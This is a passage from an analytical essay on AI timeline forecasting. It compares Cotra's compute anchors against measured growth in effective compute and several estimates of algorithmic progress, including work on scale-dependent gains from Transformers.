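If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, it takes 2.5 years to grow by one OOM. At 10.7 times a year, it takes just under one year. The table applies both rates to three of Cotra's medians, starting from 1e23 FLOP in 2020, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3.

| Requirement | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1e28 FLOP (lifetime) | 2033 | 2025 |
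| 3e34 FLOP (medium horizon) | 2049 | 2031 |
| 1e41 FLOP (evolution) | 2065 | 2037 |

The middle row nearly reproduces Cotra's published median at the old rate and Crox's mean at the new one. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 OOMs apart at both rates, but their dates are 33 years apart at the old rate and 13 at the new one. If the mixture of anchors has a spread of 5.7 OOMs, the standard deviation of the date falls from 14 years to 5.5. Forecasters' dates can therefore converge even if nobody learns more about how much compute is needed.

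This only works while the fast growth lasts. Crox thinks physical compute can keep growing at its current pace until about 2030. After that, a developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres that train the next model and about as much again for those that run it. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7 times a year until 2030, reaches about 2e33 FLOP, and then goes back to growing 2.5 times a year. It would then meet a requirement of 3e34 FLOP in 2033, two years later than in the table, but would not meet a requirement of 1e41 FLOP until 2049.

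The measured rate also conflicts with Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved by a factor of 3 each year from 2020, they would have passed her cap of 2 OOMs in 2024 and her cap of 3 OOMs in 2026, so four of her six anchors would already have reached their caps. Either the caps were far too low, or the measured rate doesn't reflect the kind of progress she meant to cap.

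### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress indirectly, usually by estimating how much of the improvement in AI models comes from extra compute and attributing the rest to algorithms. Any error in the estimate of compute's contribution therefore carries over to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates. A 2024 Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of three each year. Both reviewers use this figure. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two later estimates, which put the yearly reduction at factors of 3.5 and 10, also cover what developers do after pre-training.

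In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published a central estimate of 6 times a year. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, using the overlap between the benchmarks that different models had taken. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in its LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

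The estimate of progress is sensitive to k, which divides the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20× a year. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 is different. Across the three families, with statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50× a year, and each family has only four models. For the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, the estimate is 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

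One check favours the average value of k. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms account for about 0.3 of that. With the average k, the remaining 0.25 corresponds to physical compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to what Epoch AI measured directly.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher numbers. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the pre-training stage. For each level of capability, the analysis takes the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fits a line through their compute over time. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year in the median of these lines and 60-fold a year in an average weighted by judgement. The post's forecast for the following year is a 20-fold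 fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

These figures measure how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first. A later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the larger model's training compute isn't counted in the small model's total. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their calculation for this reason. The first transformative model will have no equally capable model to copy, so a forecaster who uses a rate of 16 or 60 times a year to predict its arrival will get too early a date.

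At the low end, the online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised in February 2026) argues that better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, not counting the adoption of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A factor of ten over that period is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra and Davidson were criticised for assuming. For example, GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent project called nanochat matches it for $73, about 600 times less. The author, who disclaims expertise, roughly guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning the code to the chips for 2.5 and better training data for 8. On those figures, algorithms in the narrow sense improved by a factor of 1.3 a year over the seven years, or 1.9 if the data and the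 tuning are counted too.

Suppose physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and the gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude, the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon median.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Where the figure comes from | Growth in effective compute a year | Years per OOM | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | 3.6 | 1.8 | 21 |
| 1.3 | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 4.7 | 1.5 | 17 |
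| 3 | Epoch AI's 2024 study | 10.8 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 6 | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 22 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 50 | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 180 | 0.4 | 5 |

The top of the range looks implausible, since it implies that developers reached the medium-horizon median in 2025. Even without it, the wait varies by a factor of two or more, although every row uses the same requirement.

Growth could also speed up, as in Davidson's model, if AI takes over more of the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and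 colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even that gain comes to only 9% a point when spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025. The calculation is admittedly rough, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow.

### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates above treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. Under this assumption, an algorithm that cuts compute by a factor of three on a small training run does the same on a huge one. Ho and colleagues state the assumption and say they lacked the data to test it.

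In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute was saved by the biggest algorithmic change of the past decade, the move from LSTMs, the networks that language researchers commonly used before 2017, to Transformers. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers, and tuned the learning rate for each. To predict text equally well, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a lenient standard, and 29 times as much at a stricter standard that takes larger runs to reach. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

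The gains from the other innovations they tested look the same at every scale. They built a "retro" Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and its compute needs grew with performance at almost the same rate as the modern one's. They also tried changes to five parts of the training recipe, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), and most cut compute by less than a factor of two. At small scale, the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9.

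To reconstruct progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing data and parameters gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that Epoch AI's 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023. The gains from the first two changes grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

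The extrapolation is long, because the largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total if the difference between the two growth rates is 25% larger or smaller. Researchers have also done far less work on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments don't cover training data or anything invented after 2023.

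Other work has found similar results. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a University of Chicago team added three improvements that work at any scale to a small version of GPT-2, for a combined saving of 3.5 times. One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of FLOP, so the saving in FLOP is probably smaller. From the literature, the team estimated the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. *Model Carving* (2026) presents a training method in which a model optimises its own structure. For one family of models, its saving grew from 1.33 times at 140 million parameters to 1.71 times at 1.3 billion, but it was much smaller in ordinary Transformers.

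Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach results, it puts the gain at 21,400 times if compute grows as it did, but only 155 times if compute stays at 1e18 FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months for developers at the frontier and every 13 months for someone with a fixed amount of compute, who got nearly all of that gain from the switch to Transformers. Forethought adds that the share of the gain that depends on growing compute may be even higher, because Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant saving of 2 times. Two other studies found savings of 7 and 20 times that grow with compute.

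I think Forethought is right to be careful about the future. If past progress depended on rising compute, progress should slow when compute stops rising. But larger runs may also make new algorithms worth finding, and nobody can tell from today's experiments how good those will be.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version as a formula. They replace capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, with capability = min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the results, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If growth stopped, researchers might look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, and the past pattern would be a poor guide.

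### Why the requirement and the rate of progress depend on each other

Algorithmic gains that vary with scale violate the assumption in Cotra's and Davidson's models that a gain is worth the same whatever the size of the compute requirement.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year while compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. The advantage therefore grows as compute to the power 0.35, so an LSTM needs the Transformer's compute raised to the power 1.35 to match it. The comparison of the same two designs on speech, which Davidson's reviewer cited, gave an exponent of 1.18 instead of 1.35.

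Suppose researchers find another algorithm of this kind, which is no better than today's at 1e24 FLOP but has the same advantage of 1.35 in the exponent beyond that.

| Requirement before | Requirement after | Saving | Cotra's cap on total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 FLOP (lifetime) | 1e27 FLOP | 1.0 OOM | 2 OOMs |
| 3e34 FLOP (medium horizon) | 6e31 FLOP | 2.7 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 1e41 FLOP (evolution) | 4e36 FLOP | 4.4 OOMs | 5 OOMs |

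The same discovery saves more than four times as many OOMs for the highest requirement as for the lowest, which would reduce the spread of the mixture from 5.7 OOMs to 4.2. Cotra's caps rise in much the same way, so the experiments give them some support, but only if another discovery like the Transformer is still to come.

Scale-dependence also makes it unclear what "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" means. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without finding anything new, measured progress is 63% a year relative to LSTMs but zero relative to ordinary Transformers, because the saving over ordinary Transformers stays at 2 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Epoch AI's 2024 figure is largely an artefact of this kind that comes from counting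 a single switch of algorithm again each year as models grow.

These forecasts start from 2020, when developers already used Transformers, so the 352-fold gain from abandoning LSTMs came before the period they cover. The remaining gains in the reconstruction, from the DeepMind rule and smaller improvements, multiply to less than 10 times by 2023, and some of the smaller ones are older than 2020. By this count, Cotra's estimate of 30 to 40% a year was less wrong than Alexander suggests. But the count leaves out better data and the reasoning models that developers introduced in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models are worth about 10 times as much pre-training compute.

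The DeepMind rule shows how unclear "2020 algorithms" has become as a reference point. The rule raises the requirement in Cotra's formula but counts as a 3.7-fold algorithmic improvement in the reconstruction. It makes little difference at 1e20 FLOP and matters increasingly above that, so researchers in 2020 had little reason to look for it. But the imagined researchers in Cotra's and Davidson's definitions, with years to practise on far more compute, would surely have found it. Whether the rule belongs to "2020 algorithms" therefore depends on how much practice the forecaster imagines those researchers having.

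### What growth rates leave open

The trends in spending, chips and algorithms measured in this section show how fast developers are progressing, but they provide almost no information about how much compute human-level AI requires. Every measurement would look the same whether the requirement were 1e31 or 1e41 FLOP.

These measurements do give a lower limit. Crox's estimate of 1e27 FLOP for the systems of late 2024 is equivalent to about 1e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, if algorithms improved threefold a year in between. Those systems were not transformative, so a forecaster can remove the part of the distribution below 1e28. For a bell curve centred on 3e34 with a spread of 5.7 OOMs, this removes about 13% of the probability, raises the median by about 0.9 OOMs and cuts the spread to 4.7 OOMs. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, the limit would be 2e27 and would remove less of the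 probability.

Alexander goes further and argues that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds but are not yet generally intelligent. But Cotra's horizon describes how a developer trains an AI, so it differs from METR's, which describes the tasks the AI can complete. The short-horizon anchor also has a median of 1e31 FLOP. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year from GPT-3, it would reach only about 1e30 by late 2026, so a developer could still be an order of magnitude short even if that anchor were exactly right.
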